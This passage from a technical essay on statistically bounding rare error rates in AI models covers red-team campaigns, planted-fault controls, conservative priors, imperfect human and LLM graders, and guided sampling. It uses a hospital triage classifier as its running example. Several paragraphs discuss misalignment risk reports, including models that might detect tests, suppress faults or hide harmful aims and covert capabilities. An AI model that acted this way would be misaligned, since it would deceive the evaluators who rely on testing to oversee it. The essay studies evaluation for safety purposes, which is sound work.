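These comparisons depend on the choice of p0 and p1. If p0 is a tenth of p1 instead of half, the hospital's crossing rate nearly doubles, to 0.043%. If the acceptable rate is zero, a single confirmed error rules it out, whatever p1 is. Kaur similarly notes that a harmful answer testers can reproduce shows that a model is capable of giving it, but no clean result can show that a model is incapable.

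Kaur also calculated how likely each of the eight suites of test prompts is to detect an improvement. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and its successor to 0.5%. The chance that a suite would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level ranges from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Seven of the suites are far too small for this comparison but large enough to put a useful bound on a single model's rate, because a model with a 1% rate would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers.

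These calculations take only the number of prompts from the suites. Kaur based the assumed harm rates on sparse published estimates and says that other assumptions would change the percentages. The suites also measure different things, since XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit is best read as a statement about samples of these sizes, which would hold for any suite with as many independent prompts.

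Kaur measured how closely two of the suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real use. Their prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 queries from real users. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the suites' results to ordinary users, but it doesn't show that the prompts are unlike the requests of people who attack a model on purpose. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

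### When a whole search is one trial

The likelihood ratio can also handle a search in which an expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer, but n then counts whole campaigns. An expert who tries a hundred prompts this way has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with another person or another random seed, and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the method is counting individual prompts.

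Two new probabilities replace the error rates. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign finds a harmful answer if the model is unsafe, and q0 the chance that it finds one if the model is acceptable. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds on "unsafe" by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's error rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if q0 is 0.85, because the campaign gets a harmful answer out of almost any model, five campaigns that find nothing are weaker evidence than one with q0 = 0.1. Kaur made up these numbers to show the structure. Published attack success rates usually correspond only to q1, but weighing a failed attack also requires q0.

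Measuring q1 requires a *positive control*, a model known to have the fault. The hospital's engineers could train a copy of the classifier to misjudge one kind of patient and see how often physicians find the fault without being told what it is. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the faults.

The control also needs to be repeated. If nine of ten campaigns find the planted fault, the 95% lower bound on q1 is only 61%. With q1 at 0.61 and q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.43, compared with 0.11 if q1 really is 0.9.

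A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that detects a test may suppress a fault that the control displayed. Kaur acknowledges that using a control as a stand-in is an assumption, and that q0 is even harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Both problems are worse for undiscovered kinds of error. The physicians can measure how well they find faults that someone thought to plant, but they have to guess how well they would find others.

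Kaur's result that no feasible set of prompts can certify very rare harms assumes roughly independent trials, for which the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the harm. The result would not apply to an adaptive search if the number of trials it needed grew more slowly. Kaur calls the existence of such a search the most important open question about the result.

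### What can justify a strong prior

If feasible tests provide little evidence about very low rates, a strong claim about those rates needs other support, such as the developer's record. Suppose a method of development has met its target in all of n earlier products. Starting from ignorance about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that someone has established that the old ones met the target.

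Redundancy looks more promising. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and the majority decides, the system fails about three times in 10^12 runs, provided the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible test can establish independence at this level. Suppose each program fails once in 10^5 hours. If their failures were independent, joint failures would occur around once in 10^10 hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any, and the engineers would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

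A mathematical proof avoids sampling, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For triage, nobody has a formal description of which patients are urgent. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining several kinds of evidence, and expected some improvement, but far less than the missing orders of magnitude.

Whatever its source, an expert's belief is hard to turn into a full probability distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, therefore ask for only one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the error rate is below 0.05%". They then use the most pessimistic prior that agrees with it. If the expert has confidence 1 − x that the rate is at most y, this prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y, and x on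 a rate of 100%. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong is then

x + y − xy.

For the expert in the example, this is 1.05%, or 6,300 errors a year, even though the expert is 99% sure that there are fewer than 300. Almost all of that figure comes from the remaining 1% of doubt.

A few clean checks help a great deal, because one correct prediction rules out an error rate of 100%, and further ones make any very high rate implausible. The worst case falls to 0.057% after 50 clean checks, but only to 0.0501% after all 3,000. No number of checks can bring it below 0.05%, because the expert didn't say how far below 0.05% the rate might be.

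To get past this floor, the expert has to believe there may be no errors at all. If the statement also includes a 10% chance of perfection, 3,000 clean checks raise that chance to at least 33% and lower the worst-case error probability to 0.033%. With enough clean checks, the chance of perfection approaches certainty. Bishop and colleagues think engineers can defend such a belief more easily than a belief in a tiny failure rate, because it can rest on a program's simplicity and on formal verification. The hospital might be able to defend a belief in possible perfection for a rule that sends every infant to a physician whatever the classifier's output. That belief is hardly credible for the classifier itself, which learned from examples and makes 600,000 confident predictions a year.

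The case that prompted this work was the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then closed most of the gap between the requirement and the evidence by finding that one failure in 1,000 would be enough. This was partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on how the software was produced and an analysis of its code. Later tests that represented real use supported that figure with high confidence.

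Winkler and colleagues dislike deliberate pessimism and recommend using a prior that contains everything one knows. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they set the prior average at 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the results from the 167 patients lower the expected risk from 0.15% to 0.022%.

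That is a sevenfold fall on very little evidence. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reaction in 167 patients. The estimate falls so far because the curve they fitted to their two judgements gives the new agent about a two-thirds chance of a risk below one in a million. Few radiologists would say they believed this. The prior average and the 95% limit both seem modest, and the strong belief comes from the shape of the curve between them. Anyone who offers an informative prior for a model's error rate should therefore report how much probability the prior puts on rates far below anything the tests could measure.

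But their warning that pessimism can backfire is sound. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The screening programme had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three bound, the chance that she was ill is about 2%. If it is set at the average of a posterior informed by medical experts, the chance is 5.3%. The more pessimistic assumption about the test thus made the danger to the child look smaller. Similarly, a hospital that compares an upper bound on its classifier's error rate with its physicians' average error rate may reject the classifier even when it is safer.

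### Relying on what a model cannot do

AI developers now make claims that clean tests alone could not support, however many there were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that show up across many situations). The report's grounds include experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an alignment assessment. The first is the argument from a developer's record, and the last is a search that found nothing severe.

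Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that is right, even a model with harmful aims would have difficulty doing great damage unnoticed.

The argument from capabilities works like the backup system at Sizewell. The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that a model has the hidden fault, multiplied by the probability that a model with the fault could cause one. If tests could reduce the first probability only to 5%, and the second were 1%, the risk would be 1 in 2,000. Evidence about capabilities can lower the second probability without anyone needing to find the fault.

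It has its own weaknesses. A model might hide abilities as well as aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

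The argument also weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

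## What if those who check the answers make mistakes?

A physician who reviews a triage decision can make two kinds of mistake: agreeing with a wrong label, or flagging a correct one as wrong. An oracle's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real errors that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct predictions that it flags. (Medical papers usually report the specificity, which is 1 − f.)

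### Correcting the count

If a share p of the predictions are wrong, physicians flag s of those and f of the rest:

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the true error rate:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen gave this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for working out how common a disease is. It requires s to be larger than f. If they are equal, the oracle flags right and wrong predictions at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about p.

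Suppose the physicians catch 80% of errors and never raise a false alarm. After 3,000 checks without a flag, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.1%. Dividing by 0.8 gives an upper bound of 0.125% on the error rate, or 750 errors a year instead of 600.

False alarms do more damage when errors are rare. Suppose f is exactly 0.5% and the physicians flag 15 of the 3,000 predictions. A perfect classifier would produce 15 flags on average, so the formula estimates an error rate of zero. But after 15 flags, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.77%, and the bound on the error rate is

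(0.77% − 0.5%) / (0.8 − 0.005) = 0.34%,

or about 2,000 errors a year. The true number may still be zero.

No flags from this oracle would be suspicious. Even with a perfect classifier, that would happen only about three times in ten million, and the formula would give an error rate of −0.63%. The most likely explanation would be that the physicians' false-alarm rate is lower than the hospital thinks.

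### Why more checks stop helping

The hospital has to measure f and s. Suppose a panel of specialists establishes that 1,000 predictions are correct, and the physicians, who don't know this, flag five of them. That gives an estimate of 0.5% for f, but the true value could easily be 0.2%. If it is, we would expect only about six false alarms in 3,000 predictions, so some of the 15 flags are probably real errors.

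Checking more predictions doesn't resolve this. Even if the physicians checked enough to be certain that the flagged rate was 0.5%, the 95% lower bound on f would still be 0.197%, and the error rate could be as high as 0.38%. That is higher than the upper bound of 0.34% from only 3,000 checks with f known exactly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows where the floor comes from. Rewritten for error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

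[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where q is the flagged rate, n is the number of checks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of reference predictions known to be right and wrong. More checks shrink only the first term. When p is small, most of what remains comes from the false-alarm rate.

The panel would need to supply about 21,000 correct predictions, instead of 1,000, to lower the bound in the example to 0.1%. If it can do that much work, it should check the classifier directly, since a reliable panel would get the same bound from 3,000 checks that found no errors.

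This floor affected an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. About 1.5% of the tests were positive, and the test's measured false-alarm rate was 0.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the survey's revised analysis estimated that 0.7% to 1.8% of people had been infected, while a Bayesian analysis gave 0.3% to 2.1%. Both ranges are plausible only if the true false-alarm rate was close to the measured one. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for uncertainty in that rate and found a second peak in the posterior at zero prevalence, so all the positives might have been false alarms.

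The same problem is easy to overlook when a language model does the checking, because n can be very large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. The correction relied on 164 pairs with known answers, of which the model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three in 94 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper's intervals include this uncertainty, but they depend on the assumption that both rates are constant across all the pairs.

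### What rechecking repairs

A response to false alarms that takes less work is to have the panel recheck the 15 flagged predictions. If it finds that all 15 were correct, the hospital has no confirmed errors, and the bound falls from 0.34% to 0.125%. If the panel would dismiss one real error in ten, the combined sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the bound is 0.14% instead.

Rechecking flags does not find the errors that physicians missed. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical studies usually confirm only the people who tested positive, which leaves the missed cases uncounted. The panel could recheck a random sample of unflagged predictions, but the rule of three limits what this new search can show too. If all 300 predictions in the sample are right, up to 1% of the unflagged predictions could still be wrong.

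Measuring sensitivity on known errors takes fewer checks. If the physicians catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the lower bound on their sensitivity is about 68%. If they then find no errors in a sample of 3,000 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.15%. Since each bound can fail 5% of the time, the result can fail up to 10% of the time, even if natural errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

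The best-known measurement of what this kind of rechecking misses comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each one (or a sample, for the two largest sets). On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, which implied that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the figure was 6%.

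Experts then reviewed 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, and judged 16% of them mislabelled. Since 89% of the collection was unflagged, this raised the estimated share of mislabelled photographs from 6% to nearly 20%, so rechecking only the flagged labels had missed about 70% of the errors. However, more than half of the 16% were photographs that showed both the labelled object and another one the algorithm had suggested, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those count as errors.

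### How good are current oracles?

Recent audits still find many wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flags questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. That is a good filter, but a 3% rate of bad labels is still thirty times the error rate the hospital hopes to rule out.

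*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and confirmed a wrong answer key in 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. This figure is the share of flags that proved right, which is easily confused with the share of all labels that are wrong. The paper rightly does not apply it to the tests as a whole.

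The number of label errors found also depends on who checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. One language model confirmed 191 label errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

Careful human reviewers miss things too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently read 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The first reader found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on had real defects that one reader had missed. On these figures, the second reader caught at most 60% of the defects.

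### Language models as graders

Many developers now use a language model as the oracle (an "LLM judge") and commonly report its verdicts without correcting for its mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs for six chatbots. They then split the human votes at random 100 times, each time using a tenth to measure the judge's mistakes and the rest to calculate the true win rate. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be far too wide to estimate an error rate near 0.1%.

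They also asked whether a fixed number of human labels is better used to calibrate a judge, which can then grade unlimited answers, or to estimate the rate directly. Under their formula, if a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and half the answers are wrong, using the judge is better when it is right more than 85% of the time. When one in 1,000 answers is wrong, it would have to be right more than about 99.9% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to meet this standard, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

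Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test is stricter when there are few human labels to calibrate the judge. In their simulations, which use 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%, the judge helps if it is good enough. But if the failure rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 100 human-labelled answers would contain a failure only about 10% of the time, so there would usually be no failures from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures.

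Better statistics help somewhat. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimates them separately for different levels of judge confidence. This lowers the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which is at most the gain from collecting roughly 40% more labels. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 takes ten times as many labels. The method also accepts some bias to reduce the overall error, which is reasonable when the goal is an estimate but awkward when it is a guarantee.

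A more serious problem is that a judge's error rates can change with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma, with s − f at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. At the hospital, the physicians' sensitivity on the old classifier's errors may likewise not apply after retraining.

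If a judge flags nothing, the correction may not work. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, its automatic quality gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate flags nothing, the true defect rate can't be inferred without independent human data. This is right for their gate, which missed all 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero. If human data had shown a sensitivity of at least 20%, 100 independent conversations without a flag would have put an upper limit of about 15% on the defect rate.

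The language model inside that system had flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not to these notes. An oracle's sensitivity therefore has to be measured on the whole system's final reports.

### When the oracle has the model's blind spot

The correction uses an average sensitivity, which must apply to the errors the model actually makes. Suppose the triage classifier makes 6,000 confident errors a year. In 5,400 of them, the patient has an unusual presentation that the physicians misread in the same way. The physicians catch 95% of the other 600. The hospital measures their sensitivity on ordinary errors, gets 95%, and applies the correction. With enough checks, the estimate will settle at 600 errors a year, a tenth of the true figure, with a very narrow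 interval around it.

Reviewers could easily share the classifier's mistakes if it learned from physicians' decisions. Where those physicians were consistently wrong, the classifier would learn the wrong answer with high confidence, and reviewing physicians with the same habits would approve it. Northcutt and colleagues found signs that models trained on ImageNet had learned its wrong labels. On photographs whose labels reviewers had corrected, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some of this change may be an artefact, because ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, had chosen the photographs for review and suggested the corrections.

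Language models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models, even from different companies, shared more of their errors. As a result, a model used as a judge tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

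Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often language models share a grading model's confident errors. They studied Jev, which grades submissions against set criteria and gives a confidence with each grade, and had three language models grade the same material. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have matched. For a second grading model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated the errors.

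If the hospital's oracle missed 96% of the classifier's confident errors, its sensitivity would be 4%, and 3,000 checks without a flag would limit the error rate only to 2.5%, or 15,000 errors a year. The physicians may well do better. Many of the grades in the study were matters of judgement, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the graders may have followed different conventions from the human raters, in which case some shared "errors" would be differences in standards. But the result shows that sensitivity measured on ordinary errors could greatly overstate sensitivity to confident ones.

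A second oracle helps only if it makes different mistakes. For triage, the hospital could look at what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether someone the classifier had sent home needed emergency surgery that night. This check doesn't depend on anyone recognising the unusual presentation. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar approach in τ-bench, which tests AI agents by comparing the final state of a database with the intended one instead of asking a language model to judge the conversation. Outcomes are imperfect evidence too, because some patients recover despite a wrong decision and others deteriorate after a right one.

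## What does a guided search prove?

Suppose the physicians suspect that the triage classifier makes most of its errors on one group of patients, who account for 5% of its confident predictions. They use 2,700 of their 3,000 checks on this group and 300 on everyone else, choosing at random within each, and find no errors.

The rule of three limits the error rate to 0.11% in the suspicious group and 1% in the rest. The rest makes up 95% of the predictions, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%, or 5,700 errors a year. The suspicious group's limit doesn't need to be added, because if both rates were at their limits, only one search in 400 would find nothing. If 3,000 random checks had found no errors, the bound would have been 0.1%, nearly ten times lower for the same amount of work.

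More generally, if group h makes up a share W_h of the predictions and gets n_h checks, the bound after a search that finds nothing is about

3 × the largest value of W_h / n_h.

This bound is smallest, at 3/n, when every group gets checks in proportion to its size. So when a search finds nothing, choosing where to look can't improve the bound and usually makes it worse. The search puts no limit on the error rate of a group that gets no checks. If the physicians had spent all 3,000 checks on the suspicious group, every prediction outside it could still be wrong.

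### Why the find rate is not the error rate

A guided search is useful because it finds errors sooner. Suppose the physicians' suspicion is right, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of the 30,000 predictions in the suspicious group and 0.1% of the other 570,000. There would then be 3,000 errors in the group and 570 outside it, for an overall error rate of about 0.6%. On average, 3,000 random checks would find 18 errors, while the guided search would find 270. But the error rate among the guided checks would be 9%, about fifteen times the true overall rate.

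Because the physicians know how they divided their checks, they can correct for this. *Stratified sampling* estimates the rate in each group and weights it by the group's size:

estimated error rate = Σ W_h × (errors found in group h ÷ n_h).

With 270 errors in the suspicious group and none among the other 300 checks, this gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%. The method is unbiased, so its estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be some way off. About three in four such searches would find no error among the 300 and so put the number of errors outside the group at zero, when there are 570. The rest would overestimate that number, because each error found there counts as 1,900 in the estimate.

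The table shows how the result changes when the checks are divided differently. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated yearly total.

| Checks in the suspicious group | Checks in the rest | Errors found, on average | Standard error (errors a year) | Upper bound if the search finds none (errors a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,850 | 18 | 810 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 102 | 490 | 860 |
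| 2,700 | 300 | 270 | 1,050 | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 300 | no estimate for the rest | 570,000 |

The second row gives the most precise estimate. It follows Neyman's rule, which makes n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the error rate in the group. The estimate is as precise as one from about 8,750 random checks, but the physicians would have to guess the two error rates beforehand. The third row finds far more errors than the first two, but its estimate is less precise than one from random checks.

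A more precise estimate doesn't necessarily give a tighter guaranteed upper bound. If the 1,000 checks in one group find 100 errors and the 2,000 in the other find 2, combining an exact 97.5% bound for each group gives an overall bound of 0.94%, compared with 0.89% for 18 errors in 3,000 random checks.

### Weighting individual checks

*Importance weighting* extends the correction to searches in which every prediction has its own chance of selection. Each check gets the weight

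w = chance of drawing this prediction at random ÷ chance of drawing it in this search,

and the estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the errors found, divided by n. An error that the search was ten times as likely to pick as a random draw counts as a tenth of an error. If the checks are independent draws, the variance of the estimate is

p × (w̄ − p) / n,

where w̄ is the average weight of all the errors in the target distribution, including those the search didn't find. With random checks every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to the usual p(1 − p)/n. A guided search is therefore more precise than a random one only if w̄ is below 1. When 2,700 checks go to the suspicious group, errors there have a weight of 0.056 and errors elsewhere a weight of 9.5. The average is 1.56, so the variance is 56% higher than with random checks.

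In an ideal search, w̄ would equal p and the variance would be zero. That would require every check to land on an error, so the searcher would already have to know where the errors are.

The method fails if some predictions have no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for errors that the search could never find. This rules out many search algorithms, including any that always checks the highest-scoring prediction. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) states formally that every input that can occur in use must have some chance of selection.

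A tiny chance satisfies this requirement but can be nearly as bad as no chance. Suppose the classifier misjudges all 6,000 patients who have some unusual presentation, and the search's designer, thinking they were safe, gave them a hundredth of their fair chance of being checked. Then 3,000 checks will include 0.3 of them on average, and about 74% of searches will include none. If a search does include one, that error gets a weight of 100 and adds 20,000 errors a year to the estimate. The average over many searches is the correct 6,000, but no single search gives an estimate close to that. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is calculated from the weights of the errors found, and most searches find none of these heavily weighted errors.

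### What active testing saves

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of search *active testing*. Sawade and colleagues worked out which selection chances minimise the variance, using the model's own confidence to predict where it will be wrong. For a model with confidence c in a prediction and an expected overall error rate of R, the chance of selection is proportional to

√((1 − 2R)(1 − c) + R²).

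They tested this on a spam filter and two handwritten-digit classifiers, with error rates of 2% to 3%. For the spam filter, 70 labels chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as 200 chosen at random.

But the formula relies on the model's confidence, which is misleading when the model makes confident errors. With R at 0.5%, a prediction with 99% confidence is about 20 times as likely to be selected as one with 100% confidence. Sawade and colleagues evaluated a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model that is often far too confident. Their method rarely selected the classifier's extremely confident mistakes, and random sampling gave better estimates.

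A separate model can be a better guide than the model being tested. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found that an image classifier's own scores underestimated the loss (a measure of how bad a prediction is) on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of separately trained networks picked out most of these mistakes. With ensembles as guides, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image collections, and about half as many on a harder one. In another experiment the best guide was a random forest, a type of model that takes less compute. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making different mistakes from the tested model. They also gave every input a minimum chance of selection to keep any weight from becoming enormous.

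The savings for language models are smaller. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used small models to choose test questions for versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. The median reduction in squared estimation error was 32%. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to having about 50% more labels. In one case the method did badly because the data contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. When the model is confidently right but the label is wrong, the example looks like a confident error, so a search for confident errors will also collect the oracle's mistakes.

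*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that predicts the correct answer for every input. For each checked input, the method subtracts the loss implied by this model's answer, then adds back the average implied loss over all inputs. This removes the variation that the second model can explain. With up to 500 labels on two image collections, the older kind of active testing did worse than random sampling because its guide predicted the losses poorly. The new method beat random sampling in every setting but one, where they were about equal. Its confidence intervals are valid only in the limit of many labels.

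Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses importance weighting every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score raised to a power γ, with a floor so that every post has some chance. In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

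Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when selection depends too heavily on the score. With 10,000 checks, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many checks. Raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. To detect this overreliance on the score, they track the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which at γ = 4 was only about 1% of the number of checks. For the hospital's split of 2,700 and 300, the effective sample size is 332. A random sample of 332 with no errors would give a bound of 0.9%, close to the 0.95% calculated above.

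Cutting the number of labels by a factor of two to four is worthwhile when labels are expensive. But ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many checks, and most of these reductions apply to making an estimate more precise rather than to providing a guarantee.

### A guaranteed bound from a guided search

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a method that aims to give a guarantee. The steps are to find the conditions in which a system tends to fail, test those conditions heavily, and then weight the results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in normal operation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the mathematics.

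They first train a statistical model on simulator runs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe starting conditions. Each later test then draws its starting conditions from the suspected failure region with probability α, and from normal operation with probability 1 − α. This mixture is a safeguard against a bad guide. Every condition keeps at least 1 − α of its normal chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The upper bound on the failure rate, which fails with probability at most β, is

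p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where p̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample.

They applied it to a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, with a million simulations and β set to one in a million. The upper bound on the failure rate was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from a million random simulations. The true rate was about 0.0137, so the bound was about 0.0001 too high, compared with 0.0006 for the random method.

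With only 3,000 checks, the formula gives a much weaker bound. Suppose the hospital sets α to one half, draws the targeted checks from the suspicious group, and finds no errors. The first two terms are zero, but at 95% confidence the third is still 0.57%. A simpler argument gives a better bound. Every prediction keeps at least half its normal chance of selection, so each check finds an error with probability at least p/2. The rule of three limits p/2 to 0.1%, so p is at most 0.2%, which is still twice the bound from random checks.

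If the checks instead find errors at the rates assumed earlier, the formula gives a bound of about 1.4%, compared with 0.89% from random checks. More checks would shrink the third term, but at 95% confidence the second term is smaller than the margin from random checks only if weighting cuts the variance to about 37% of what it is under random checks. At the one-in-a-million level that Dietrich and colleagues chose, cutting it to 78% is enough. The method is therefore best suited to simulators that take little compute and to very high confidence levels, and less suited to a few thousand checks by physicians. DNV also points out that the guarantee depends on whether the simulator resembles the real system and whether the normal operating conditions are chosen correctly.

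### Finding more errors than the confidence scores predict

A search that doesn't record each input's chance of being selected can't estimate the error rate, but the errors it finds can still reveal something about the model. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, looked for images on which a classifier's confidence was fragile. They measured how much they had to alter each image to change the predicted label, then checked the images that needed the least alteration compared with others of similar confidence.

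The standardized discovery ratio is the number of errors a search finds divided by the number that the model's confidence scores predict. One test of this measure used a cat-and-dog classifier trained without any black cats. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the guided search found four times the predicted number of errors after 20 checks and more than twice the predicted number after 50. Four other methods, including random sampling, stayed near the predicted number. Checking the least confident predictions found more errors in total, but only about as many as predicted.

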